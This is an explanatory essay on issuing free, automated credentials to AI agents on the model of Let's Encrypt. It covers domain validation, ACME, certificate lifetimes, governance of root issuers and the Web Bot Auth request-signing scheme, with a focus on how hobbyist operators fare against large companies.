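# Free, automated credentials for AI agents on the model of Let's Encrypt, and who should govern them

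## What agent credentials prove, and why small developers are at a disadvantage

An AI agent is software that acts on someone's behalf, for example by requesting web pages or filling in forms, and it usually relies on a language model to choose its actions. The agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it, need not have made the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Websites have begun to ask agents to identify themselves, and an agent can respond with a credential, a signed statement that others can check. One proposal is to issue these credentials free and automatically, as the non-profit service Let's Encrypt does with certificates for any website.

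A hobbyist might run an open-weight model on a home computer and ask it to find a hotel room within a budget. The agent requests the hotel's rate page from a home broadband address. Its request includes a user agent, a line of text that names the software, but the hotel has never seen that name. The software could be a customer's helper, a scraper copying every price on the site, or one of ten thousand copies that a single person started that morning. The hotel, or more often the content delivery network that filters its traffic, has to decide almost at once whether to serve the page, refuse it or pose a challenge.

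In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues measured how often such requests fail. They sent two probes to 555 merchants' sites: a plain web client whose user agent named the probe and linked to its operator, a Toronto company, and an automated browser with the same label. Neither probe disguised itself or solved a challenge. At 105 sites (18.9%) neither could read the home page, and among the 35 travel sites the share was 43%. Of four large merchants that the team examined closely, three refused both probes at their offer pages but served an ordinary, unlabelled browser that an AI assistant operated while a person approved each step. A hobbyist who labels an agent honestly may therefore be refused where an unlabelled browser is served. However, an unreadable page is not always a deliberate refusal, and the team did not send a famous company's agent to the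 same sites, so the figures cannot show that a known name would have fared better.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

The user-agent line doesn't prove who an agent is, because anyone can type any name into it. Public-key cryptography provides evidence that is harder to fake. The agent's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible. The software uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key made the signature and that the message hasn't been altered since. Generating keys, signing messages and checking signatures require no permission or payment.

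The mathematics does not establish whose key it is. To address this, a certificate authority (CA) issues a certificate, a short file stating that a public key belongs to a certain name until a certain date. The CA signs the file with its own private key, so the reader needs the CA's public key and a reason to trust it. CAs typically keep their most valuable key, the root, offline and use it to certify intermediate keys, which sign the certificates of ordinary applicants. Software follows these signatures up to the root, which no higher key certifies. A browser accepts a root because the maker of the browser or operating system has put it on a list called the root store.

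When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that the certificate names the bank's domain and has not expired, that its signatures lead to a root in the store, and that the server holds the private key. People call this arrangement the Web PKI (public-key infrastructure). These checks do not establish whether the bank is solvent or the site's operator is honest, and a fraudster who owns a domain can obtain a valid certificate for it.

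With agents, the roles are reversed. The visiting agent presents the credential, and the website is the relying party, which checks it and acts on the result. Somebody would also have to maintain the equivalent of a root store for websites to consult.

### Four things a credential can claim

Discussions of agent identity run together at least four claims, and establishing them costs very different amounts.

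The cheapest thing for a credential to prove is continuity, meaning that an agent belongs to the same party as before. If an agent signs every request with the same key, a site can keep a record of how the key's holder has behaved, and no issuer is needed. But new keys are also free, so an operator whose agent has been banned can return with a new key, or with many at once (a Sybil attack). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

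The next thing a credential can prove is control of a name, normally a domain name. A CA's software can give the applicant a random value, ask them to publish it at the domain, and check that it is there. This is called domain validation, and a protocol called ACME automates it. The check costs almost nothing, but the applicant must have a domain. The site learns which name to associate with the agent's behaviour, but not who is behind that name.

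A third claim is that a known person or company is accountable for the agent. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use "thin" identity to mean tying an AI's actions to a human principal, and compare it to the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Their "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another as an actor in its own right, is harder to establish, and a website deciding whether to serve a page can mostly ignore it. To verify thin identity, someone has to check a passport, a company register, a phone number or a payment card. Reid and colleagues observe that such methods do not scale easily. These checks also require hobbyists to give up some privacy that people visiting with a browser keep.

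The last claim is that the agent runs stated software, or that it will behave in a stated way. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains why these are separate claims. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training and test results, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model now running is the one on the card. Other credentials identify the running process or container but don't show what it will do next. The same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, and an attacker can slip new instructions into the text an agent reads. A hobbyist running an agent at home also controls the machine and can make it report whatever software he likes. Hardware that signs a report of what it has loaded would reduce this problem for people who own it, but it would not prove how the agent will behave.

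A machine can check the signature on any of these statements for free, but a valid signature doesn't show that the statement is true. Of the four claims, a machine can verify only continuity and control of a name at almost no cost.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *IDs for AI Systems*. They argue that a site can rely on an agent's ID only if the ID arrives unaltered, its stated author is the real author, it belongs to the agent that presents it, and the site trusts the author. They call an ID system verifiable when it defends against failures of the first three conditions. This definition doesn't cover trust in the author or the accuracy of the ID, and a signature can be valid even when the author has signed a mistake.

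Current designs for agent credentials combine several claims, which makes it easy to overlook how well each one was checked. The domain registrar GoDaddy, in *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport*, describes a scheme with two certificates per agent, one for the agent's domain name and another for its software version, so changing the code requires a new registration. Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, proposes adding a trust level from L0 to L4 to the standard certificate format. The proposal is an individual draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, and has no formal standing there. Any certificate authority (CA) could issue these certificates, so a site that relied on the trust level would depend on how carefully the issuing CA had checked before assigning it.

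### How large companies gain

*FP-Agent* (2026) describes a few ways an operator can help websites recognise its agent. The operator can publish the agent's user agent and the range of network addresses it uses. It can enrol in a registration programme, such as the list of verified bots kept by Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for websites. Or it can sign requests under Web Bot Auth, an emerging scheme in which sites check the signature against a key the operator has published.

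All of these suit a large company. A site's staff know its name before any check, so they can see its assistant in a log and decide that their customers probably use it. Its agents connect from data centres with fixed addresses, whereas a home connection may change its address from week to week or share one with the neighbours. The company can pay someone to fill in applications, answer complaints and ask networks to reclassify traffic they have mislabelled. It also has so many users that a merchant who blocks it loses sales, while a hobbyist's agent has only one user.

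Size also matters among the networks that control access to websites. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* says that Cloudflare sits in front of roughly 20 percent of all websites, and argues that large players will still get what they need through paid arrangements while small start-ups and academic researchers lose out. That opinion piece is about crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, and they differ from an agent on a single errand. But in either case, one network's decision can set the default for a great many sites. For example, De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that one large network's standard setting for new domains blocks any bot the network takes for an agent from pages with advertising.

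Platforms also issue identities to their own agents. In a draft posted with the IETF (2026), the provider serves as the trust anchor, vouching for the agents it manages and taking responsibility for their operation, while each agent carries only a light credential. This is sensible engineering for a company with a million agents. But a person who is his own provider would have to become a trust anchor, and no site has a reason to accept him as one. South (2025) warns of a "two-tiered web" in which identified agents get in and anonymous ones face restrictions. The warning appears in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards.

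Many websites refuse even well-known bots. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that over half of reputable news sites disallow GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, in robots.txt, the file in which a site states its wishes to automated visitors. Between 40 and 50 percent did the same to several other prominent bots, including ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for them. A site can single out a bot only if it can name it. The motive is often money. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 showing that Google's search crawler took about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back, OpenAI's about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000. A credential would not change those ratios. The incumbent's advantage is therefore limited to being easy to recognise when a site is willing to admit some agents, and to giving the site somebody to negotiate with when it is not.

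*FP-Agent* points out that not all agents identify themselves, and a hobbyist can always run an agent through an ordinary browser without disclosing it. For now, this may work better than disclosing it, but only until detection improves, and it leaves the site unable to tell a careful operator from a careless one.

### The missing issuer

In an August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describe the problem hobbyists face when agents meet on the open internet with no common authority over them. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers and credentials to their own agents, they write, but self-hosted agents "have no comparable issuer", and a commercial operator has no incentive to issue identities to agents it does not control. They consider the technical standards mature,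 but say nobody has built an issuer that enough parties trust.

They name Let's Encrypt as the closest analogue because it solved what they call the equivalent problem for encrypted websites with a free, automated certificate authority. They think no single party has the standing to convene a similar effort for agents or a way to fund it, and they suggest a standards body with government money. They add that revocation, cancelling a credential before it expires, is weak in decentralised systems. The usual substitute is short-lived credentials, which they consider a poor fit for long-running agents. This last problem seems less serious, because an agent that runs for months can renew its own credential without help.

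The comparison with Let's Encrypt goes back to Chan and colleagues. In 2024 they noted that if services came to require IDs, people who run their own agents could be locked out or forced to use a company's agents. They offered Let's Encrypt as "a potential inspiration" and imagined a similar service working with the software that runs models, but left the practical details to future work. They also recommended that services continue to admit agents without IDs.

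Neither work tests the idea, and I'd-like-to-see-your-papers is exactly where the analogy strains.

Website operators who require credentials from an agent want to know who is responsible for it, but Let's Encrypt establishes only who controls a domain name. Reid and colleagues themselves want infrastructure that binds each agent to a verified human principal, so that one person cannot pass for many, and a free automated certificate authority like Let's Encrypt does not do that. A hobbyist who owns a domain can already get a free certificate for it, but he has no issuer whose assurances about his agent would persuade a website operator to admit it.

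The proposed remedy rests on the prediction that free, automated credentials would get small operators' agents admitted to sites that now refuse them. That will happen only if three conditions hold.

Credentials have to be free in practice, so that someone with a home computer and no staff can obtain and renew one without an application, a fee or a sponsor. This is plausible for credentials that prove continuity or control of a name, but doubtful for those that prove accountability, because somebody has to pay for the checking.

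Sites then have to accept the credential. A browser has no commercial reason to reject a website with a valid certificate, but a merchant or publisher may have several reasons to reject an agent with a valid credential. Researchers could test how much a free credential helps by sending the merchant census's declared probe to the same 555 sites from the same address, with and without the credential, and counting the home pages that open. Another run with a large company's credential would show how much of the remaining gap in access comes from the company's name.

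Finally, someone trustworthy has to control the list of root issuers that sites accept. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cautions that IDs that depend on certificate authorities inherit those authorities' security weaknesses. If sites accept every issuer that applies, an attacker can exploit the most careless one. But if a single content delivery network or AI company decides which issuers are accepted, it can exclude those that serve rivals' or hobbyists' agents, and free issuance will have achieved very little.

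## Let's Encrypt: free certificates for any website

Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates to the public since December 2015. By January 2026, 60.7% of all websites used them, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026). Anyone who wants to copy the service for AI agents needs to know how much of that success came from Let's Encrypt itself and how much came from the fact that browsers already checked certificates.

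### The market before 2015

Websites need certificates for HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol by which browsers fetch pages. Without encryption, anyone on the path between reader and site, such as the owner of a café's wifi, can read the page or change it. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, put the share of page loads that still used plain HTTP in 2015 at 55 to 70%. (Most of the service's founders are among the authors, so their account is well informed but not disinterested.)

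Price was one reason. In mid-2015 the five largest CAs that sold certificates charged an average of $178 for a single domain for one year, and $766 for a wildcard certificate, which covers every subdomain. GoDaddy charged $69 for a single-domain certificate and Symantec charged $399, though browsers treated all domain-validated certificates the same. From 2011, StartCom, a CA that browsers later stopped trusting, gave away certificates for non-commercial use but charged to revoke them.

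The work of getting a certificate probably deterred website owners as much as the price did. An administrator had to generate a key and a certificate request with obscure commands, prove control of the domain, pay, sometimes wait for days, and then edit the server's configuration. Usability studies found that installation alone often took over an hour, and administrators had to repeat the whole process every year or so. A 2013 survey that Aas and colleagues cite found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and administrators let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse before renewing them. A bank could easily handle this work, but it was enough to keep a small site, such as a choir's, from using encryption.

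### Founding, and the use of another authority's root

Two groups separately set out to fix this. In 2012 Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, led work on a protocol for issuing certificates automatically. At the same time Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla were leading a team building a free CA at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The two groups began working together in May 2013 and founded the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit, to run the service. They chose a non-profit because it has no owners and has to be fairly open about its affairs.

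ISRG had no full-time employee until April 2015, and its developers came from Mozilla and the EFF. In late 2014, Mozilla, the EFF, the network company Cisco and the content delivery network Akamai committed the money for equipment, hosting and the first salaries. The Internet Society's *Let's Encrypt Today* (2015) reports that by the public launch on 3 December 2015, the project had fourteen sponsors and had issued over 26,000 certificates in its closed trial.

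ISRG had money and code, but browsers would not accept its certificates because none had ISRG's root in its store. A new CA can apply to each root program, but acceptance only puts the root into future versions of the software. After Google accepts a root, it may take years for most Android devices to have it. ISRG looked into buying a root that browsers already trusted, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million. It made a few offers but did not end up buying one.

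In October 2014 IdenTrust, an established CA, agreed to cross-sign for Let's Encrypt, which meant using its own trusted root key to sign a certificate for Let's Encrypt's intermediate key. Browsers could then follow the signatures on a site's certificate up to IdenTrust's root, which was already in their stores, so they needed no update. IdenTrust presumably took on some risk by cross-signing, since browser makers hold a root's owner responsible for the certificates that lead back to it. It also supplied data centres that met the auditors' standards.

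All the major root programs had accepted ISRG's own root by August 2018, more than two and a half years after the public launch. Without an established certificate authority willing to vouch for it, Let's Encrypt might have spent those years issuing free certificates that browsers rejected, even with sponsors and working software.

### An ACME order, step by step

The automation depends on ACME, the Automated Certificate Management Environment, which the IETF published as a standard in 2019. Suppose a volunteer runs a birdwatching club's website at birds.example. She installs an ACME client, a program that communicates with the CA for her. The EFF's client, Certbot, is popular with people who run a single server.

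The website operator's client first creates an account by generating a pair of keys and registering the public one with Let's Encrypt. The client signs later requests with the private key, so the operator needs no password. Let's Encrypt does not ask for the operator's name, a payment or a reason for wanting a certificate, and since June 2025 it has not stored the email address that some clients send.

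Next the client places an order listing the names the certificate should cover. For each name, the CA replies with a random value, the token, and a list of challenges the client can use to prove control. In the HTTP challenge, the client puts a file containing the token at a set address under birds.example. In the DNS challenge, it adds the value to the domain's records in the Domain Name System, the directory that translates names into network addresses. Aas and colleagues counted 266 million successful challenges in 90 days of 2019, of which 86% used HTTP and 13% used DNS. Let's Encrypt accepts only the DNS challenge for a wildcard certificate, because someone who can edit the domain's records could create any subdomain anyway.

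The client reports that it is ready, and the CA checks for the token. This step is the most vulnerable because the domain has no certificate yet to protect the check. Networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and an attacker who announces a false route can intercept the CA's request and answer it. *Multi-Perspective Validation & Geoblocking FAQ*, a guide on Let's Encrypt's community forum, reports that attackers obtained a valid certificate from another CA this way during an attack on Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service.

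Let's Encrypt defends against false routes by checking from several places at once, since a false route that affects one region may not reach the others. Since 2024 it has made five requests per check, one from its main data centre and four from remote networks. The main data centre and a quorum of the remote networks must receive the right answer. CAs and browser makers have since made the practice compulsory for every CA. *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (Bonjean, 2026) gives the minimum from 15 March 2026 as three remote locations. SwissSign, a Swiss CA, lists an increase to four in June and five in December.

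Once the CA has verified control of the domain names, the client sends a certificate signing request containing the public key from a new key pair for the website, separate from the account key. The website's private key stays on the volunteer's server. The CA signs the certificate and the client downloads it. Certbot can also edit the server's configuration to use the certificate. ACME has no separate renewal procedure, so the client places another order before the certificate expires.

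No employee of Let's Encrypt takes part in issuing certificates, and none can issue one by hand or make an exception. This removes the misjudgements and social engineering that had led other CAs to issue false certificates. But a mistake in the automated check affects everyone who relies on it. In early 2018 Franz Rosén, a security researcher, found that on many shared hosting services a customer could pass one type of challenge for somebody else's domain. The challenge was secure only if hosting companies stopped customers from uploading certificates for names they did not own, and many did not. Let's Encrypt disabled the challenge at once, allowed it again for a few hosts without the flaw, and eventually replaced it. In January 2022 a different validation error led it to revoke about two million certificates. ACME has since added an extension that lets a CA tell clients to renew early,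 before such a revocation takes their sites down.

### Rate limits and public logs

A free automated service needs to limit how many certificates a person, or more often a faulty script, can request. Let's Encrypt's *Rate Limits* sets a maximum of 50 certificates per registered domain every seven days, across all accounts. A registered domain is the part of the name that somebody buys, so shop.birds.example and blog.birds.example share the same 50. The allowance refills at one certificate every 202 minutes, and anyone with a good reason to exceed the limit can ask for an override. Let's Encrypt also allows up to ten new accounts per IP address every three hours, according to its *too many registrations for this IP*.

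Counting certificates by domain makes sense because accounts are free and domains usually are not. But the limit grows with the number of domains, so someone who buys a thousand can get 50,000 certificates a week. Let's Encrypt would not know that the domains all belonged to one person. It doesn't need to know that for its purposes, but a website trying to work out whether a thousand agents have the same operator would need that kind of information.

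Anyone can check which certificates Let's Encrypt issues. Before signing a certificate, the CA sends a preliminary version to Certificate Transparency logs, which are public lists whose operators can add entries but not remove them. Each log returns a signed timestamp that promises to include the entry, and the CA then issues the certificate. Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. Logging makes false certificates hard to hide, including any that a government forces a CA to issue, but it doesn't prevent them. According to Aas and colleagues, nobody had forced Let's Encrypt to issue a false certificate as of 2019. The logs also let outsiders count every CA's certificates without relying on the CA's own figures.

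### Growth, money and staff

EFF announced that Let's Encrypt had issued its hundred-millionth certificate after a year and a half of public operation. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and it had more unexpired certificates than all other CAs combined. ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives a total of over seven billion certificates and reports that the number of websites using the service rose from 492 million to 762 million within the year.

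The website figures are a better measure of how widely a CA is used. A 90-day certificate needs replacing at least four times a year, so counting certificates overstates the use of a CA whose certificates expire quickly. Website counts are also biased, because they give a family blog the same weight as a search engine. In 2019 Let's Encrypt served 35% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular, but only 5% of those in the top thousand.

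The service has always been cheap to run. ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, and in May 2019 it had 13 full-time staff, including six who ran the infrastructure and three who wrote software. Donated services and hosting, which the budget leaves out, reduced the cost considerably. ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*, a collection of the group's tax filings, shows expenses of $7.9 million and revenue of $9.6 million in 2024. Those figures include ISRG's other projects. Its latest report lists 25 staff in total and attributes 50.8% of spending in the first ten months of 2025 to Let's Encrypt. If the share was similar in 2024, Let's Encrypt cost about $4 million that year, or less than one cent per website.

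Costs stay this low only because machines do all the checking. If a person spent one dollar's worth of time checking each of the 762 million websites, the total would be almost a hundred times ISRG's 2024 budget. An issuer of agent credentials could hope for similarly low costs only if it, too, checked nothing beyond control of a name.

ISRG also depends on sponsors and donors continuing to give. In 2018 corporate sponsors provided 83% of its funding. By 2025 sponsorships provided 40%, grants 24% and contributions 23%. In 2023 it spent $2.65 million more than it received, and its net assets fell from $5.9 million to $3.4 million. Its ten directors include people from Cisco, Mozilla, Amazon Web Services, the hosting company OVHcloud, the EFF and the University of Michigan, as well as independent members. Large companies have therefore paid for much of the service and helped to govern it. They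 had good reason to, since companies that make browsers or sell hosting also benefit from encryption on other people's sites. It is much less clear whether large AI companies would pay to get rival agents admitted to websites.

### Why encryption spread

Willison (2025) reports Let's Encrypt statistics showing that HTTPS protected 39% of Firefox traffic at the start of 2016 and about 80% in late 2025. ISRG puts the figure at over 95% of page loads in many parts of the world. Both can be right, since the first is an overall figure for a single browser and the second leaves out the regions that lag. ISRG says it can't claim all the credit for the increase, and the evidence supports this.

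StartCom's offer had shown that free certificates alone were not enough. Aas and colleagues argue that combining them with automation made the difference, and that each depended on the other. A CA can't afford to give away millions of certificates if staff handle each one. And if certificates cost even a little, automatic renewal fails when the credit card on file expires.

By 2019, around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and many of their customers got HTTPS without asking for it. Software for cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies offer customers, accounted for 17.5% of the certificates requested in December 2018 and January 2019, and for almost half of the names on them. Certbot ran at half of the network addresses that requested certificates but obtained only 16% of the certificates. So many people running their own servers used the service, but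 most of the growth came through intermediaries that could turn on encryption for thousands of customers at once. A free issuer for agents might spread the same way, through the software that hobbyists already use to run models.

Chrome, Firefox and other browsers also began to mark plain HTTP pages with a warning, which gave site owners a reason to get a certificate even if they had never worried about eavesdroppers. The founders' paper doesn't measure this effect separately from that of free certificates. A clean separation may be impossible, because browser makers could hardly have warned visitors away from small sites while a certificate cost $178.

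The paper's figures show that Let's Encrypt can account directly for only part of the spread of HTTPS. In 2019 its certificates secured only 3.6% of the full encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's beta version, although by then 72 to 95% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS. Connections and page loads are different measures, but the gap is so wide that most encrypted traffic must have gone to sites with other CAs' certificates. The team also followed 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to January 2019. The number without HTTPS fell from about 62,000 to 20,000, while the number using Let's Encrypt rose from zero to about 30,000. Even if all 30,000 were new to HTTPS, at least 11,500 others adopted it with a certificate from another source. Let's Encrypt's contribution is clearest among small sites, which account for little traffic but are the closest parallel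 to hobbyists' agents.

When Let's Encrypt launched, browsers already checked certificates, and thanks to IdenTrust they accepted its certificates immediately. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a 2012 standard that lets domain owners publish their keys in the DNS without a CA. No browser supported DANE, so site owners had no reason to use it, which in turn gave browser makers no reason to support it. Seven years later, almost no web servers used it. Most websites today are not set up to check an agent's credential, so a new agent issuer would start much closer to DANE's position than to Let's Encrypt's.

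### The phishing dispute

A phishing site, which imitates a bank or a shop to steal passwords, can have a valid certificate because its owner does control the misspelt domain. According to Aas and colleagues, this is probably the most frequent complaint about Let's Encrypt. They acknowledge that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2018, and that many phishing and malware sites had certificates from Let's Encrypt. Some critics wanted CAs to do more to stop such sites.

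Those counts show that criminals use the service, but not that it made phishing more successful. Encryption was spreading to every kind of site in the same years, so phishing sites could be expected to adopt it too. The harm depends on whether victims took the browser's padlock as a sign that a site was legitimate, and many people probably did after years of advice to look for it.

Let's Encrypt argues that a CA is poorly placed to police content. A CA checks a domain only briefly, when it issues a certificate, and the owner can change every page an hour later. It can only respond to bad content by denying a certificate to the whole domain. Aas and colleagues ask whether a CA should revoke a major news site's certificate because one advertisement on one page carried malware. Any filter would also reject some innocent applicants, and someone would have to decide what counts as safe. Browser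 makers and search engines see far more of a site's content and can block a single page, as Google's Safe Browsing service does.

Let's Encrypt once checked domains against Safe Browsing before issuing certificates, but stopped for these reasons. It still refuses people and organisations on the US Treasury's sanctions list, and sanctions limit the service it can offer some governments, so its certificates have never been available to every website. Browser makers dealt with the confusion by moving away from marking HTTPS as a positive sign and towards warning about its absence.

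The argument is persuasive for websites because another party could take on the policing. If an agent issuer adopted the same policy, it would give credentials to both scrapers and careful assistants, and each website would need its own equivalent of Safe Browsing to tell them apart. Large content delivery networks already collect that sort of information about traffic, but a small shop on its own server doesn't, and might find it easier to refuse every agent it doesn't recognise.

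### Extended Validation

CAs also sold certificates with more information about the site's owner. For Organisation Validation, a CA checks public business registration documents, and for Extended Validation (EV), it checks the applicant's legal identity more thoroughly. Both require people to submit and examine documents, so they are slower and more expensive. For sites with EV certificates, browsers used to show the company's name beside the web address.

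By 2019, Chrome, Firefox and Safari had dropped that display or were about to. Research had found that users did not notice or did not understand the distinction between levels of validation, so the display protected hardly anyone. EV also had a technical weakness. Browsers treat all valid certificates for a domain equally, so an attacker who fraudulently obtained a domain-validated certificate for a bank's domain could use it in place of the bank's EV certificate. Let's Encrypt has never offered either of the higher levels, because it can't automate the checks and considers the benefit unclear.

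Large companies kept paying for certificates even when free ones were available. In 2019, over 83% of the hundred most popular sites used certificates with one of the higher levels of validation, while 18% of all trusted certificates had that validation.

Checked identities may still be useful for agents. EV depended on a person glancing at a name and drawing the right conclusion, whereas a website's software would read an operator's name from a credential every time. But the site's staff would still have to write a rule that treats checked operators better than unchecked ones. Such a rule would put hobbyists with only a free credential at a disadvantage, but without it operators would have little reason to pay for the check.

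### Six-day certificates and the end of online revocation checks

When someone steals a website's private key, the site's owner is supposed to have the certificate revoked. Browsers can learn of this by asking the CA about the certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) or by checking a list of revoked certificates. Neither method has worked reliably, and some software doesn't check at all, so a thief may be able to use the key until the certificate expires.

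OCSP also revealed to the CA which site a visitor at a given network address was opening. Let's Encrypt was answering over four billion OCSP queries a day at the start of 2025, and says it never kept the data. It switched the service off in August 2025 and relies on published revocation lists instead. ISRG reports that the change caused no major problems.

Certificates that expire sooner reduce the need for revocation. Since 15 January 2026, anyone can choose a certificate that lasts 160 hours, just over six days (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). These certificates contain no address for checking revocation by either method (Aas, 2025, *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025*). A stolen key is useful for 160 hours at most, compared with up to 90 days for an ordinary certificate. The six-day version remains optional because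 not everyone has fully automated renewal, but the default lifetime will fall to 45 days by 2028 as limits tighten for all CAs.

Short lifetimes make the holder more dependent on the issuer. ISRG generally advises renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life, which for the six-day version is after roughly 107 hours. That leaves 53 hours before the certificate expires, compared with a month for a 90-day certificate, and a longer outage at the CA would start to take sites offline. An issuer can also cut somebody off within a week by declining to renew, without adding anything to a public revocation list. An issuer of agent credentials could easily stop a harmful agent this way, but it could also quietly exclude a harmless one, so any rules for such an issuer should require it to publish refusals and hear appeals.

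The other change removes the need for a domain name. Let's Encrypt (2025) issued its first certificate for an IP address, the number that identifies a device's connection on the internet, on 1 July 2025. These certificates became generally available along with the six-day ones. Other CAs charged up to $90 a year for IP address certificates, according to BetaNews' *Let's Encrypt makes free security certificates available for IP addresses*. Let's Encrypt issues them only with the six-day lifetime, because IP addresses change hands more often than domain names. The applicant has to answer the challenge from a server at that address, since the DNS is not involved.

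A hobbyist could in principle get a certificate for his home IP address without buying anything. But many home routers block incoming requests, and some internet providers put many customers behind one address, so the CA may be unable to reach his machine. If he does get a certificate, it shows only that he controlled the address that week. His agent also couldn't use it as a client certificate, which identifies a visitor to a website, because ISRG scheduled the end of those for May 2026 to comply with new root program rules.

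## Web Bot Auth: signing requests with a key published at a web address

A hobbyist who can't get a client certificate can instead identify his agent with Web Bot Auth. He publishes a public key at a web address he controls, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The request includes the address, so any site that receives it can look up the key and check the signature. An IETF working group adopted a draft of the scheme, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), on 1 September 2026. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The draft builds on a general IETF standard from 2024 for signing web requests. The September version still appears to be the latest. It expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it, and details may change before it becomes a standard.

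### One signed request

Suppose the hobbyist has published his key at agent.example, and his agent asks hotel.example for its rates. Every web request carries headers, which are short labelled lines such as the user agent. A signed request has three extra headers. Signature-Agent gives the address agent.example. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with some settings. Signature contains the signature.

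The signature must cover either the name of the site, hotel.example, or the full address of the page. It must also cover the Signature-Agent entry, so that nobody can present a valid signature under a different address. The settings include creation and expiry times, which Meunier and Major recommend keeping no more than 24 hours apart. They also include a fixed tag, web-bot-auth, and a key identifier, which is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the public key.

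To sign a request, the agent's software assembles a short text B, with one line for each covered part and a final line for the settings. It computes a signature s = Sign(private key, B) and sends s but not B. The hotel's server rebuilds B from the request and checks that Verify(public key, B, s) succeeds. If anyone changes the site name, the address or the expiry time in transit, the rebuilt B differs from the signed one and the check fails.

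The server still needs the public key. It connects to agent.example over HTTPS and checks the site's certificate as a browser would; a free certificate from Let's Encrypt is enough. It then requests the key directory, a list of public keys in a standard format, from a reserved path and picks the key whose hash matches the identifier in the agent's request. It keeps a copy of the directory so that it doesn't need to fetch it again for the agent's later requests.

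A site doesn't have to do any of this. If it doesn't recognize a key, the draft allows it to either fetch the key or discard the signature. It can fetch the keys of well-known companies in advance, but a hobbyist's agent depends on the site making an extra request to an address supplied by an unknown visitor. Site owners have reason to be cautious, because an attacker could give the address of a machine inside the site's own network, or of a server that sends an enormous file very slowly. Meunier and Major recommend limiting the file size, the number of keys and the time a fetch may take.

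If a site can't fetch the key, it is advised to treat the request as "unverified" rather than invalid, and to handle it like an unsigned one. For a hobbyist, this may well mean a block or a challenge.

The minimum signature also allows replay, in which someone copies a signature and reuses it. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who sees it can attach it to a different request to hotel.example until it expires, such as a booking instead of a question about rates. HTTPS hides the signature from eavesdroppers, but a delivery network that decrypts the traffic can read it. An agent can reduce the risk by also signing the page's path and the request's method, which distinguishes reading a page from submitting a form. To protect the form's contents, it has to add and sign a hash of them. Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, reports that no verifier he observed checks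 for repeated signatures. He runs an open-source implementation of the protocol and sets its signatures to expire after 60 seconds.

### The hobbyist's credential from start to finish

The hobbyist first needs a domain name. One with a common ending such as .com usually costs about $10 to $20 a year. He may be able to get a free subdomain instead from a company that hosts small websites.

He then needs a server that sites can reach at any time. His home computer is a poor choice, because his router may block incoming requests and the computer may be asleep when a site requests the key. The directory is one small file that rarely changes, so an ordinary web host can serve it, often for free. The host's software, or an ACME client he runs himself, gets the certificate from Let's Encrypt.

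He generates a key pair on the computer that runs the agent, to use for signing requests. This pair is separate from the one for the directory's HTTPS connection, and the host never needs the private signing key. He puts the public key in the directory file, uploads the file, and sets up the agent to sign its requests. Programmers have published implementations in several languages, including Python and Rust, so he doesn't have to write the cryptography himself.

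The agent can now sign requests from home, from a laptop on a train or from a rented server, because the signature doesn't depend on the network address. A large company therefore gets no advantage from its fixed addresses at a site that checks signatures.

The host has to let him put the file at the reserved path and label it with a particular media type, and some free hosts may not. Meunier and Major also allow a key file at any other HTTPS address, if the agent marks the address accordingly. In principle, he could publish his key on somebody else's website and wouldn't need a name of his own. But Singh found that at least one major verifier accepts only an older form of the Signature-Agent header, which can't include that mark, so a name whose reserved path he controls is safer for now.

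No AI developer takes part in any of these steps. The signature doesn't depend on which model the agent uses, and the headers contain no field for the model's name. Someone running an open-weight model gets the same credential as someone paying for a commercial one, but still depends on several other parties.

| What he needs | Usual price | Who provides it | How they could stop him |
|---|---|---|---|
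| A domain name | About $10 to $20 a year | A registrar, which sells the name, and the registry that runs the ending | Suspend the name or refuse to renew it |
| Or a subdomain | Often free | The owner of the parent domain | Take it back |
| Hosting for one small file | Often free | A web host | Close his account |
| A certificate | Free | Let's Encrypt or another CA | Refuse to renew or revoke it |
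| A signing key pair | Free | His own computer | They can't |

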